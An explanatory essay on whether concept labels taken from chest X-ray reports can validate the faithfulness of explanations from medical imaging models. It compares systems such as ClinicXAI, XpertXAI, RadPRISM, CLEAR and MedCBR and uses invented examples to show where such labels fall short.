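# Clinical Concept Labels from Radiology Reports as Ground Truth for Explanation Faithfulness

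## Radiology reports, clinical concepts and faithful explanations

Some medical imaging models take an X-ray or a scan and return both a diagnosis and reasons for it. The reasons are clinical concepts, which are named findings such as "nodule", "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) or "enlarged heart" that a radiologist could cite in support of the same diagnosis. To score these reasons, researchers need to know which concepts were right for each image. For most images the only record is the report that a radiologist wrote for the patient's doctor, so researchers use a set of rules or a language model to label each concept yes or no from the report's text. These report-derived labels then serve as ground truth, the answers that count as correct in the scoring. Often a clinician has checked some part of this process, which may be the list of concepts, the reading of the report or the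 reading of the image.

An explanation is faithful only if it identifies what the model used to reach its output. Labels from radiology reports describe the patient, so a high score against them may not show that the model reasons as a radiologist does. The question here is whether such labels can establish faithfulness, and most of the evidence on it concerns chest X-rays.

### What a chest X-ray report contains

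The chest X-ray is the most common imaging study in medicine, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, writes the report mainly for the doctor who ordered the examination. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) reviewed six sets of guidelines from radiologists' professional bodies and found that the referring physician was the main audience in all six.

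*How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a RadiologyInfo.org guide for patients, describes the usual parts of a report. History gives the reason for the examination, for instance that a 64-year-old man with past lung cancer has a new cough. Comparison lists the earlier images that the radiologist compared with the new one. A short Technique section describes how the hospital took the image. Findings covers the chest area by area, for example "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion" (a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall). The Impression comes last and matters most to the referring doctor. It gives the main findings, their likely causes and any advice, such as a CT scan for a new nodule.

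Omissions make radiology reports hard to turn into labels. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report should answer any specific clinical question that came with the request, so it is closer to a reply than to a full list of findings. Radiologists also differ in how much they include. *Radiology reporting*, a 2018 article, describes a range from long lists of positive and negative findings to brief reports of what the radiologist thinks likely. The patients' guide explains that when a report does not mention an area, the radiologist usually looked and found no problem there. But only three of the six guidelines in the review by Farmer and colleagues recommend reporting normal findings at all, so an unmentioned finding may be absent, present but not relevant, or overlooked.

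Radiologists also work from more than the image. Johnson and colleagues report that radiologists at the Boston hospital where the MIMIC-CXR records originated could see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and previous images. An X-ray model usually gets only the pixels, so some of what the radiologist wrote may have come from information the model never had.

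### Why image datasets take their labels from reports

Researchers take concept labels from radiology reports because expert annotation is expensive. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, each with a free-text report, and no hospital could spare radiologists to read them all again for research. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) reports that many concept-based models do without expert annotation because it is expensive and slow.

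Other large collections also use software to label most of their images from the reports. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 223,458 chest X-rays. According to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a rule-based program extracts 14 observations from the reports, and radiologists annotated only 200 examinations for validation and 500 for testing. PadChest, a Spanish collection, has 160,868 images. People labelled the reports for over 20,000 of them, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest.

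Taking concept labels from reports saves a lot of expert time, even when an expert takes part. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) needed about 20 minutes of one radiologist's time for a list of concepts, and software then searched for those concepts in the reports of 35,893 X-rays. Reading the X-rays themselves at a minute each would take roughly 600 hours.

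### Concept bottleneck models, heatmaps and written explanations

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They tested it on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space to predict the severity of arthritis. In their notation, a concept predictor *g* turns the image *x* into a list of concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a diagnosis predictor *f* turns the scores into the output, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The image can affect the output only through the scores.

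In an invented example, an X-ray shows a mass at the hilum, the root of the lung where the main airway and blood vessels enter. The concept predictor returns 0.9 for "mass", 0.8 for "enlarged heart", 0.7 for "irregular hilum" and 0.1 for "effusion". The diagnosis predictor for suspected cancer gives "mass" a weight of 3, "irregular hilum" a weight of 2 and the other two a weight of 0, and subtracts 3. The sum is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 − 3 = 1.1, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of 75%. If a radiologist overrules the model and sets "mass" to 0, the sum falls to −1.6 and the probability to 17%.

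This kind of edit is an intervention, and Koh and colleagues built the design around it. They note that an intervention changes a concept's value inside the model and does not show what would happen if the finding itself changed in the patient. In their example, a model may base its arthritis grade on swelling, although swelling does not cause arthritis.

In the invented case, the two highest scores belong to "mass" and "enlarged heart", but "enlarged heart" has a weight of 0. Displaying the top two scores would give the user a reason that played no part in the diagnosis. XpertXAI, the model in the 2025 paper by Rafferty and colleagues, displays the two highest-scoring concepts. XpertCausal, its 2026 successor, ranks concepts by how much each contributed to the predicted diagnosis, which is a better rule if the aim is to report what the model used.

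Report-derived labels suit this design because it needs a concept label for every training image. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for example, uses 13 of CheXpert's labels as the concepts from which a model predicts whether an X-ray is normal. How closely the concept scores match the labels depends on the training. Koh and colleagues could train the two predictors separately, so that the diagnosis predictor learned from the true concept values, or jointly, which can shift the concept scores toward whatever helps the diagnosis.

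Most imaging models have no such layer, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which they compute after training. The most common in radiology is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that mattered most to the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, explains two ways of making one. Grad-CAM traces gradients, which measure how much small changes inside the network affect the output, back from the predicted diagnosis to a late layer. LIME hides parts of the image in turn and fits a simple model to the way the output changes. Both methods show where the important regions are, but a user who sees colour over the hilum cannot tell whether the model responded to a mass, a swollen vessel or the edge of a tube.

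A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces prose, so its explanations, unlike those of a concept bottleneck model, can include any concept in the radiologist's vocabulary. *CXR-LLaVA*, trained partly on MIMIC-CXR reports, writes text in the style of a radiology report. The model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) produces step-by-step reasoning patterned on a radiologist's. But these models have no bottleneck, so nothing in their construction forces the diagnosis to depend on the findings in the text, and Aktas and colleagues warn that the prose may be a rationalisation after the fact.

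In 2025 Rafferty and colleagues ran several of these methods on one X-ray from a cancer case with a hilar mass. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (a related method that assigns each part of the image a share of the output) produced coloured regions. CXR-LLaVA produced a report that missed the mass and wrongly suggested a pneumothorax. XpertXAI returned "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum". Only the outputs of CXR-LLaVA and XpertXAI consist of concepts, so only they can be compared directly with labels from a report.

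### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing software. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier authors with both terms, but medical researchers still use their paper as a source for the distinction, as in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026).

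They illustrate the gap with a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, because it learned to imitate human reasons, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no cue to distrust it. Aktas and colleagues point out that radiologists are in the same position, since a heatmap over the correct lesion looks the same whether or not the lesion drove the output.

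Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They also hold that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, so a concept bottleneck model's explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

Explanations that use medical concepts can also be judged on a third property, correctness, because a concept is a claim about the patient as well as a reason for the diagnosis. An explanation is correct if the findings it names are present on the image, whether or not the diagnosis is accurate. Aktas and colleagues similarly call for assessing a written rationale's factual accuracy separately from its faithfulness.

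One imaginary X-ray can pull the three apart. The patient has a curved spine, a heart of normal size and two healthy lungs. A fold of skin has left a line near the top of the left lung that resembles the edge of a collapsed one. A model returns "pneumothorax". Its developers trace the output and find that it came from a mistaken high score for "enlarged heart", a concept to which the diagnosis predictor had given weight through some accident of the training data. Here are three explanations that someone might attach to that output:

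| Explanation | Faithful: did the model use it? | Plausible: would it convince a radiologist? | Correct: is it on the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enlarged heart" | Yes | No, heart size is no sign of pneumothorax | No |
| "Absent lung markings" | No | Yes, given the line near the top of the lung | No |
| "Curved spine" | No | No | Yes |

Aktas and colleagues describe pneumothorax models that rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. The explanation "chest drain" would be faithful and correct for such a model, but a radiologist would reject it as a reason for the diagnosis. XpertXAI could not give this explanation because none of its 17 concepts is a drain. Any other concept list limited to accepted clinical findings also cannot express a model's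 reliance on such a shortcut.

A model's answer can be correct without being based on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes all 2,513 times that it gave an answer. Its answers were correct whenever the finding was present, but any explanation that attributed them to the X-ray would have been unfaithful.

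### Four links between a label and a faithful explanation

Suppose a model cites "mass" to explain a diagnosis of "suspected cancer", and the report-derived label for "mass" is yes. The match shows that the model reached its diagnosis from a real and relevant finding only if four conditions hold.

| Link | What must be true in this case | Clinician's check that could secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Label to report | The radiologist did write that there was a mass | Reading the report against the label |
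| Report to image | The mass is visible on the X-ray | Reading the image afresh, ideally without the report |
| Concept to diagnosis | A mass is a reason to suspect cancer | Judging the pairing from medical knowledge |
| Concept to model | The model's output depended on its detection of the mass | None by reading alone |

The first link can fail because of a misread negation or a phrase in the History section that refers to an old illness. Anyone who can read a radiology report can test this link. Testing the second link requires someone trained to read X-rays, and a CT scan may still overturn their interpretation of a shadow.

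The third question is about medicine in general, and one expert can answer much of it. For XpertCausal, a radiologist graded the link between each concept and each diagnosis as strong, weak or absent. "Mass" has a strong link to suspected malignancy. "Opacities", a looser word for pale areas on the film, has weak links to malignancy, pneumonia and cardiac failure, so a correct label for it gives much less support to any one of them.

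"Clinician-verified" can refer to any of these three checks, and none of them can replace another. A radiologist who approves a list of concepts has worked on the third link and helped with the first by choosing sensible phrases, but may not have looked at any images from the dataset.

The fourth link is a fact about the software. Two models could return the same diagnosis and the same word "mass" for the same X-ray, one because of the mass and the other because of the type of scanner. The report and the image would be identical in both cases, so someone has to test the model itself to tell them apart, for instance by changing the concept's score or covering the mass on the image and checking whether the diagnosis changes. A clinician can help design that test and judge whether the right region was covered, but the result has to come from the model.

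## How concept labels are made from reports and what the clinician checks

The simplest way to turn a report into concept labels is to search it for phrases chosen by a radiologist. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, did this for ClinicXAI, a concept bottleneck model that classifies chest X-rays as cancerous or healthy. XpertXAI, its 2025 successor, extends the method to six diagnostic labels.

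### Searching a report for a radiologist's phrases

The software keeps only the Findings and Impression sections, which removes the History and its mentions of old illnesses. It then strips out punctuation and unwanted words, leaving a list of short sentences, and searches them for each phrase on the radiologist's list. Matches inside a negative statement, such as "no nodule", do not count. The radiologist groups phrases that mean the same thing, and each group becomes one concept. For example, a report that contains "nodular density" or "nodular opacities" is marked positive for "Nodule". The software outputs a 1 or 0 for each concept, and these become the labels for the X-ray that came with the report.

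Suppose the software runs a strictly literal search for ClinicXAI's phrases on an invented report. It discards the History section, which reads "Lung cancer treated in 2015, new cough."

| Sentence in the report | Phrase found | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Findings: "Rounded opacity in the right upper lobe." | "Rounded opacity" | Mass becomes 1 |
| "The right hilum is full." | None (the list has "hilus fullness") | Irregular Hilum stays 0 |
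| "Heart size is normal." | "Normal" | Unremarkable becomes 1 |
| Impression: "Right upper lobe mass." | "Mass" | Mass is already 1 |
| "No metastatic disease." | "Metastatic disease", in a negative statement | Irregular Lung Parenchyma stays 0 |

ClinicXAI has six concepts: Mass, Nodule, Irregular Hilum, Irregular Lung Parenchyma (the lung tissue itself), Irregular Mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and Unremarkable. The search marks only Mass and Unremarkable as present, while a person reading the same report would mark only Mass and Irregular Hilum.

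The search finds the mass and handles the negation, but it misses the hilum because the wording differs, and it labels a chest with a mass as unremarkable because of a sentence about the heart. The two papers only outline their matching, so the real software may avoid both errors. But any phrase search needs rules for synonyms and for which findings a word like "normal" applies to. Negation is also difficult because one of ClinicXAI's four phrases for a healthy scan is "no evidence". The software has to ignore a negated "nodule" but count "no evidence" as a sign of health, and a cancer patient's report may well contain "no evidence of pneumothorax".

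Rafferty and colleagues argue in the XpertXAI paper that their method produces fewer false positives than CheXpert's labelling program because it accounts for negative mentions. They give no figures for this comparison, and CheXpert's program also has rules for negation.

Yes/no labels also lose information from the report. Under the rules as described, "possible nodule" counts as a yes because it is not a negative statement, so it gets the same label as a nodule the radiologist measured. A concept the report never mentions counts as a no, the same as one the radiologist looked for and ruled out.

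### What the radiologist contributed to ClinicXAI and XpertXAI

For ClinicXAI, a consultant radiologist highlighted the phrases that a doctor would use to make the diagnosis by eye in a random sample of 100 reports on cancerous and healthy X-rays. Rafferty and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant phrases, leaving 28, of which 24 indicated cancer and four a healthy scan. They attribute the imbalance to the reports, since signs of disease matter more to the experts than signs that a scan is clear.

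The 28 phrases worked poorly as separate concepts. Some were near duplicates ("nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities"), and many were rare in the data. A radiologist therefore sorted them into the six groups above, which correspond to features that medical students learn to look for. The concept predictor then matched the labels far more often.

The grouping also changed what some of the labels mean. "Mass" covers eight phrases. "Cavitary lesion" and "rounded opacity" describe something a radiologist can see on the X-ray, but "carcinoma", "neoplasm", "tumor" and "lung cancer" name a disease. If a report's Impression contains only "findings consistent with lung cancer", "Mass" is labeled yes even though the radiologist described no mass. A model that explains a cancer diagnosis with "Mass" would get the same credit on that X-ray for agreeing with the radiologist's diagnosis as it would for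 finding the right sign.

The diagnoses come from the same reports. CheXpert's program had already labelled the MIMIC-CXR reports, and under a radiologist's guidance the researchers took "Lung Lesion" to mean cancer and "No Finding" to mean healthy. They used all 1,187 "Lung Lesion" X-rays taken in the standard view, in which the beam passes from back to front, and an equal number labelled "No Finding". They trained the diagnosis predictor to predict the report's diagnosis from the report's concepts, so it learned how two automatic readings of the same text relate, without using the image. If the radiologist who wrote a report mistook a harmless shadow for a tumour, the concept and diagnosis labels would both contain the same mistake and still agree with each other.

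XpertXAI widened the vocabulary to 17 concepts. A consultant again highlighted phrases in a random sample of reports, this time drawn from each of the six diagnostic labels, and grouped the phrases by meaning.

| Diagnostic label | Concepts in XpertXAI |
|---|---|
| Healthy | Unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | Mass, Nodule, Irregular Hilum, Adenopathy, Irregular Parenchyma |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, Consolidation, Infection, Opacities |
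| Pleural effusion | Effusion, Fluid, Costophrenic Angle, Meniscus Sign |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged Heart |
| Pneumothorax | Absent Lung Markings, Irregular Diaphragm |

Some of these concepts would make informative reasons. The meniscus sign is the curved upper edge of fluid in the chest, and the costophrenic angle is the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, which fluid fills in. A radiologist who doubted the model could look for either on the image. Other concepts add very little. XpertXAI's only reason for diagnosing cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which is what the term means, and "Effusion" as a reason for pleural effusion also restates the diagnosis. Radiologists infer "Infection" and "Pneumonitis" from pale areas on the image rather than seeing them directly. High agreement with labels like these may mean only that the explanation repeats the diagnosis.

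After the consultant spent 20 minutes on the list, Rafferty and colleagues needed no further expert input. They defend relying on one expert as common practice in radiology research and argue that the risk of bias is small because the concepts come from existing reports. This reasonably answers the worry that one person might invent eccentric terms, but it doesn't address the same person's decisions about which phrases to keep and which to group together, such as putting "lung cancer" under "Mass".

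### Filling in a fixed form with a language model

A language model can recognise a phrase such as "the right hilum is full" even if that wording isn't on a list. Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *RadPRISM*, used a language model to label German reports from the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich. Their collection has 323,562 chest X-rays from 203,602 examinations between 2005 and 2024.

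Two board-certified radiologists designed the schema, a form with the same 19 concepts for every report. Six are types of support device, such as pacemakers and chest drains. Two cover the heart and the mediastinum, and the other 11 are abnormalities of the lungs, the pleura (the lining around them), the blood vessels and the bones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that the hospital ran on its own computers, filled in the form. For each concept it copied out the relevant words of the report and chose a value. Devices are either present or absent. All other concepts have four possible values:

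| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The report gives no information |
| 1 | Normal or absent |
| 2 | Ambiguous or borderline |
| 3 | Clearly abnormal |

This scale distinguishes findings the report doesn't mention from those it rules out, and uncertain findings from definite ones, which ClinicXAI's binary labels cannot do. But when Drexel and colleagues needed yes/no labels to train and test classifiers, they counted 1 as no and both 2 and 3 as yes. A report saying a mass "cannot be excluded" therefore gets the same label as one describing a definite tumour.

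A value of 0 means the report doesn't mention a concept, and the X-ray normally gets no label for it. But for abnormalities, the researchers filled in a "no" if the report described more than 65% of the other abnormalities on the form. They reasoned that a radiologist who covered that many had probably considered the missing one too and found nothing. A board-certified radiologist set the rules and the threshold based on experience with reporting. The rule is a sensible guess about how radiologists write, but nobody can confirm such a label by reading the report, because the report doesn't mention the abnormality.

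Unlike a concept bottleneck model, RadPRISM learns by matching each concept's text to a separate part of its image representation, so a concept with no text contributes nothing to that training. The researchers therefore also filled some of the empty text fields with invented sentences saying the concept was absent, but limited their number so they would not overwhelm the real ones. Many fields still stayed empty. For fibrosis (scarring of the lung), 95.1% of the training examples had no usable text, and for emphysema, 91.5% had none.

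Because the form includes devices, an explanation from a model with RadPRISM's vocabulary could at least list a chest drain as the reason for a pneumothorax diagnosis, which an explanation from XpertXAI cannot do. The explanation might still omit the drain when the drain influenced the diagnosis.

### A vocabulary of 368,294 observations

In *CLEAR*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Mistral AI's Ministral-8B, instead of a form. The model split the Impression sections of reports into short observations, 368,294 of them after duplicates were removed. In one example, it split a sentence ruling out vascular congestion, pleural effusion and pneumonia into three observations, each beginning with "No". Negative statements therefore stay in the vocabulary as separate concepts, whereas ClinicXAI's software discards most of them.

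CLEAR also differs in how it connects concepts with images. It does not take a yes or no for each concept from the X-ray's own report. Han and colleagues trained two encoders, one for images and one for text, on 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports, so that an X-ray and its report would produce similar lists of numbers. To score a new X-ray *x* against observation *oᵢ*, the model computes

*sᵢ* = cos(*v*(*x*), *t*(*oᵢ*)),

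where *v* and *t* are the two encoders and the cosine is high when their outputs point in the same direction. This gives 368,294 concept scores. A separate language model has converted each observation into an embedding *eᵢ*, a list of 4,096 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. CLEAR combines these embeddings in proportion to the scores, in outline

*z* = Σ *sᵢeᵢ*,

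and predicts diagnoses from *z*. A high score for "calcified nodule in the left upper lobe" means that the X-ray resembles, by the encoders' measure, the X-rays whose reports use such language. Nobody has marked that observation as true or false for that patient.

In an early version of the paper, the researchers described every prediction as traceable to specific radiological observations. A referee objected that the scores reflect statistical similarity and do not confirm that the finding is on the image. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the researchers agreed, replaced "traceable" with "decomposable into weighted contributions" and added a paragraph describing the link as correlational.

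Some of the extracted observations also depend on information from outside the image, such as earlier images. Han and colleagues report that phrases such as "in comparison with" appear in 14.2% of the original Impressions and only 0.40% of the extracted observations, which suggests that splitting the text removes most references to earlier images. But that count covers only explicit comparisons. In its supplement, *CLEAR* lists additional concepts selected for a concept bottleneck model, and many of them describe change, such as "Left lower lung atelectasis has worsened" (atelectasis is collapse of part of a lung) and "Left apical pneumothorax resolved". A model given a single image can detect a collapsed area but cannot tell that it was smaller last week, so a label can be true to the report and still be a poor standard for judging what the model found in the image.

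### Three meanings of "clinician-verified"

A paper about any of these systems could call its concepts clinician-verified, whether a clinician approved the vocabulary, checked each label against the report, or checked each label against the image. In the invented report, the wrong labels for the hilum and for "Unremarkable" would survive the first kind of check, because the radiologist who approved the phrase "hilus fullness" never saw this report. Someone who compared the labels with the report would correct both. Neither person would discover that the rounded opacity was really a nipple shadow, because that requires seeing the X-ray.

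Clinicians checked the concept vocabulary for ClinicXAI and XpertXAI, but neither paper describes a clinician comparing the finished labels with the reports or images. For XpertXAI, a radiologist rated several systems' explanations of 60 X-rays, but the dataset's labels did not change. Similarly, the radiologist for XpertCausal graded links between concepts and diagnoses, not the labels of individual patients.

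In RadPRISM, radiologists worked on the schema, and three radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty) also checked the language model's completed forms. Each resident read 200 reports alongside the forms and corrected whatever did not reflect the text. Agreement was high for most concepts and weak for a few. The residents saw the model's answers before giving their own, so they may have left some doubtful answers uncorrected. Residents also examined 200 X-rays in a second study, where they judged the trained model's outputs but did not revise the labels.

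The CLEAR researchers checked the extracted observations against the source reports only after a referee complained that the manuscript described no quality control or radiologist review of them. Three board-certified radiologists compared 50 observations with the reports and found almost all of them faithful to the text. This tests whether the language model invents findings, but it is less informative about findings the model leaves out, because the radiologists rated only observations the model had already produced.

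An unrelated tool with the same name, *CLEAR* (2025), converts reports into tables to grade machine-written reports, and includes expert-curated report labels for 13 conditions. Its developers acknowledge that a reference report may not contain every relevant finding in the image. Checking labels against the report's text cannot recover findings the report omits.

MedCBR, a system for breast imaging, took its ultrasound concepts from the images. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) used BUS-BRA, a public dataset of 1,875 ultrasound images from 1,064 patients. A trained radiologist annotated each lesion with 15 concepts from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast images. Five of the concepts, all listed in the paper's supplement, describe the lesion's margins (for example "spiculated",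 meaning with spikes radiating outward). Four describe its brightness and internal texture, and the rest cover its shape, the tissue behind it and other features such as calcifications. None names a disease or describes a change since an earlier scan.

The table places each system by the furthest check that a clinician made of its labels.

| System | What the clinician checked | Extent of the check |
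|---|---|---|
| ClinicXAI | Vocabulary | 28 phrases from 100 reports |
| XpertXAI | Vocabulary | 17 concepts from a sample of reports |
| XpertCausal | Vocabulary | Concepts and their links to diagnoses |
| RadPRISM | Reading of the report | 200 reports, from a collection of 203,602 examinations |
| CLEAR (Han and colleagues) | Reading of the report | 50 observations, from a vocabulary of 368,294 |
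| MedCBR, on BUS-BRA | Reading of the image | Every lesion, 15 concepts each |

RadPRISM and CLEAR are in the middle category only because of their samples. Outside those samples, the only check on RadPRISM's labels is that their vocabulary was approved. CLEAR's observations had no such approval, although radiologists later rated the relevance of some of the most influential ones. MedCBR is the only system here with a dataset in which a clinician supplied every label, and that dataset is about one nineteenth the size of XpertXAI's.

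BUS-BRA has another advantage. Its diagnoses come from biopsies, while its concept labels come from a radiologist's reading of the images, so an error in one does not automatically appear in the other. MedCBR reverses the usual order by using a vision-language model to write reports from the image, the annotated concepts, the diagnosis and the BI-RADS guideline. The concept annotations are still one radiologist's opinion, and Harmanani and colleagues warn that such annotations in medical datasets are often noisy or incomplete because observers differ and the images are ambiguous.

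Even perfect annotations would not show whether MedCBR's explanations are faithful. One part of the network predicts the diagnosis from image features, and another predicts the concepts from the same features. A language model then receives both predictions, is told to assume that the diagnosis is correct, and writes an explanation that connects them. The radiologist's labels can establish that a lesion has spiculated margins. But the network does not use the concept scores to predict the diagnosis, so switching off the part that predicts "spiculated" would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

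## Whether a label about the patient can test an explanation of the model

Suppose that the concept labels in a dataset cover every clinical finding on each X-ray and include none that is absent. No real collection comes close to this, but the assumption sets label errors aside and leaves the question of whether correct facts about patients could show that an explanation of a model is faithful.

### Present on the X-ray and used by the model

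Take an invented patient with a partly collapsed left lung and a chest drain already in place. The labels cover only accepted clinical findings, and they mark "absent lung markings" and "irregular diaphragm" as present. A model returns "pneumothorax". Its developers have tested it and know that it relied on the drain and, to a lesser degree, on the shape of the diaphragm. An explanation might name any of four things:

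| | The model used it | The model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled present** | "Irregular diaphragm": faithful, scores well | "Absent lung markings": unfaithful, scores well |
| **Not labelled present** | "Chest drain": faithful, scores badly | "Nodule": unfaithful, scores badly |

The score against the labels depends only on the row, and faithfulness depends only on the column. "Absent lung markings" gets the maximum score because it is true of the patient, and a radiologist would give the same reason, but it did not affect the model's output. "Chest drain" scores zero, although it is the only answer that would alert a doctor that the model may miss an untreated pneumothorax. If the label vocabulary included devices, as RadPRISM's does, "chest drain" would score well, even though the model and the explanation would be unchanged.

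Accurate explanations of a model's mistakes also score badly. If a model takes a nipple shadow for a nodule and diagnoses cancer from it, "nodule" is the faithful explanation but counts as wrong under the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness because an explanation method should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and human labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They would also exclude human ratings of explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That argument is slightly overstated, because developers can test a model they do not understand, although their judgment is then based on the test.

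### Two models with the same concept scores

Suppose two concept bottleneck models share one concept predictor, so each X-ray gets the same concept scores from both. Each model passes the scores to a decision tree, a fixed series of yes/no questions. One patient has a mass and an effusion, and the scores are 0.9 for "mass", 0.8 for "effusion" and 0.1 for "nodule".

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
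| First question | Is "mass" above 0.5? | Is "effusion" above 0.5? |
| If yes | Suspected cancer | Suspected cancer |
| If no | Suspected cancer only if "nodule" is above 0.5 | Suspected cancer only if "nodule" is above 0.5 |
| Diagnosis for this patient | Suspected cancer | Suspected cancer |
| Diagnosis after setting "mass" to 0 | No suspicion | Suspected cancer |
| Diagnosis after setting "effusion" to 0 | Suspected cancer | No suspicion |

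Both systems display the highest-scoring concept, "Mass". The explanation is faithful for tree A but unfaithful for tree B, which contains no question about masses. Yet any score calculated from the displayed concepts and the patient's labels must be the same for both systems, because they display the same concepts for the same patient. This holds for every X-ray in the collection, so more or better labels would not distinguish the two systems.

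The argument needs a display that depends only on the concept scores. If the developers instead displayed the concept that each tree had used, system A would return "Mass" and system B "Effusion". Both explanations would be faithful and would match the labels. Since system B's earlier explanation, "Mass", also matched the labels, its score would not change even though its explanation went from unfaithful to faithful.

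An intervention can distinguish the two trees, but comparing their diagnoses might not. If every patient in a collection with a mass also had an effusion, and vice versa, the trees would agree on every X-ray. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption would be false for the two trees on such a collection.

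### A definition with no patient label in it

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness formally. Let Φ(*X*) be the model's output for an image *X*, and *E*(*X*) the explanation. A surrogate *s* is a rule that turns the explanation back into an output, and *d* measures the distance between two outputs. Then

Faith(*E*; *d*, *s*) = ∫ *d*(Φ(*X*), *s*(*E*(*X*))) d*X*,

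where the integral adds up the distances over all possible inputs. A result of zero means that the explanation is completely faithful, and larger values mean that it is less so. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, because it stands for the mental work a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

No term in the formula records whether the patient has a mass. In the invented cancer model from the first section, the sum was 3 × 0.9 for "mass" plus 2 × 0.7 for "irregular hilum" minus 3, or 1.1, which gave a probability of 75%. An explanation that lists both concepts with their scores and weights lets a reader recompute the 75%, so the distance is zero. An explanation that lists only the mass gives a sum of −0.3, or 43%, so the distance is 32 percentage points. If the supposed mass turned out to be a harmless shadow, the correct label for "mass"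 would change from yes to no, but both distances would stay the same.

Other work on explanations defines faithfulness similarly. When an explanation lets someone simulate the model's output, the review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) measures how closely the explanation approximates that output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) covers both whether an explanation gets the model's logic right and how much of that logic it captures. The explanation that listed only the mass was accurate but left out part of the model's logic, so it failed the second criterion.

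Kumar and Ahuja's definition, written for post-hoc explanations, compares only outputs. In the collection where masses and effusions always occur together, an explanation based on tree A would reproduce tree B's diagnoses perfectly. The integral in the definition covers inputs with only one of the two findings, so in principle it would reveal the difference, but a real test set may contain no such images.

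### When comparison with ground truth misleads

Researchers who work on graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked points such as molecules, have argued over the same problem. They often plant a small pattern, such as a house shape, in an artificial graph. The pattern determines the right answer, so they expect a good explanation to pick it out. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected to careless use of this method. Chaszczewicz (2023) describes the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* The right-hand column below adds an invented chest X-ray equivalent for each pitfall, and none of these equivalents depends on a wrong label.

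| Pitfall | In a graph | On a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | The network answers "class 0" unless it finds pattern B, so it never uses pattern A | A model answers "healthy" unless it detects disease, so "Unremarkable" plays no part |
| Redundant evidence | Part of the pattern is enough for the right answer | A model diagnoses cancer from a mass alone, and the labels also list an irregular hilum |
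| Trivial explanation | A simple rule finds the pattern without consulting the network | "Enlarged heart" matches the labels for every correct diagnosis of cardiomegaly, whatever the model did |
| Weak or mismatched model | The network never learned the pattern | A model diagnoses cancer from the type of scanner, so a faithful explanation omits the mass |

The trivial explanation scores points without any connection to the model, while in the other three cases a faithful explanation is marked down. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found redundant evidence in the house pattern, since the square or the triangle inside it also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Trivial explanations are a problem in practice too. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks points by their links, almost always beat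 purpose-built explanation methods on the early artificial datasets.

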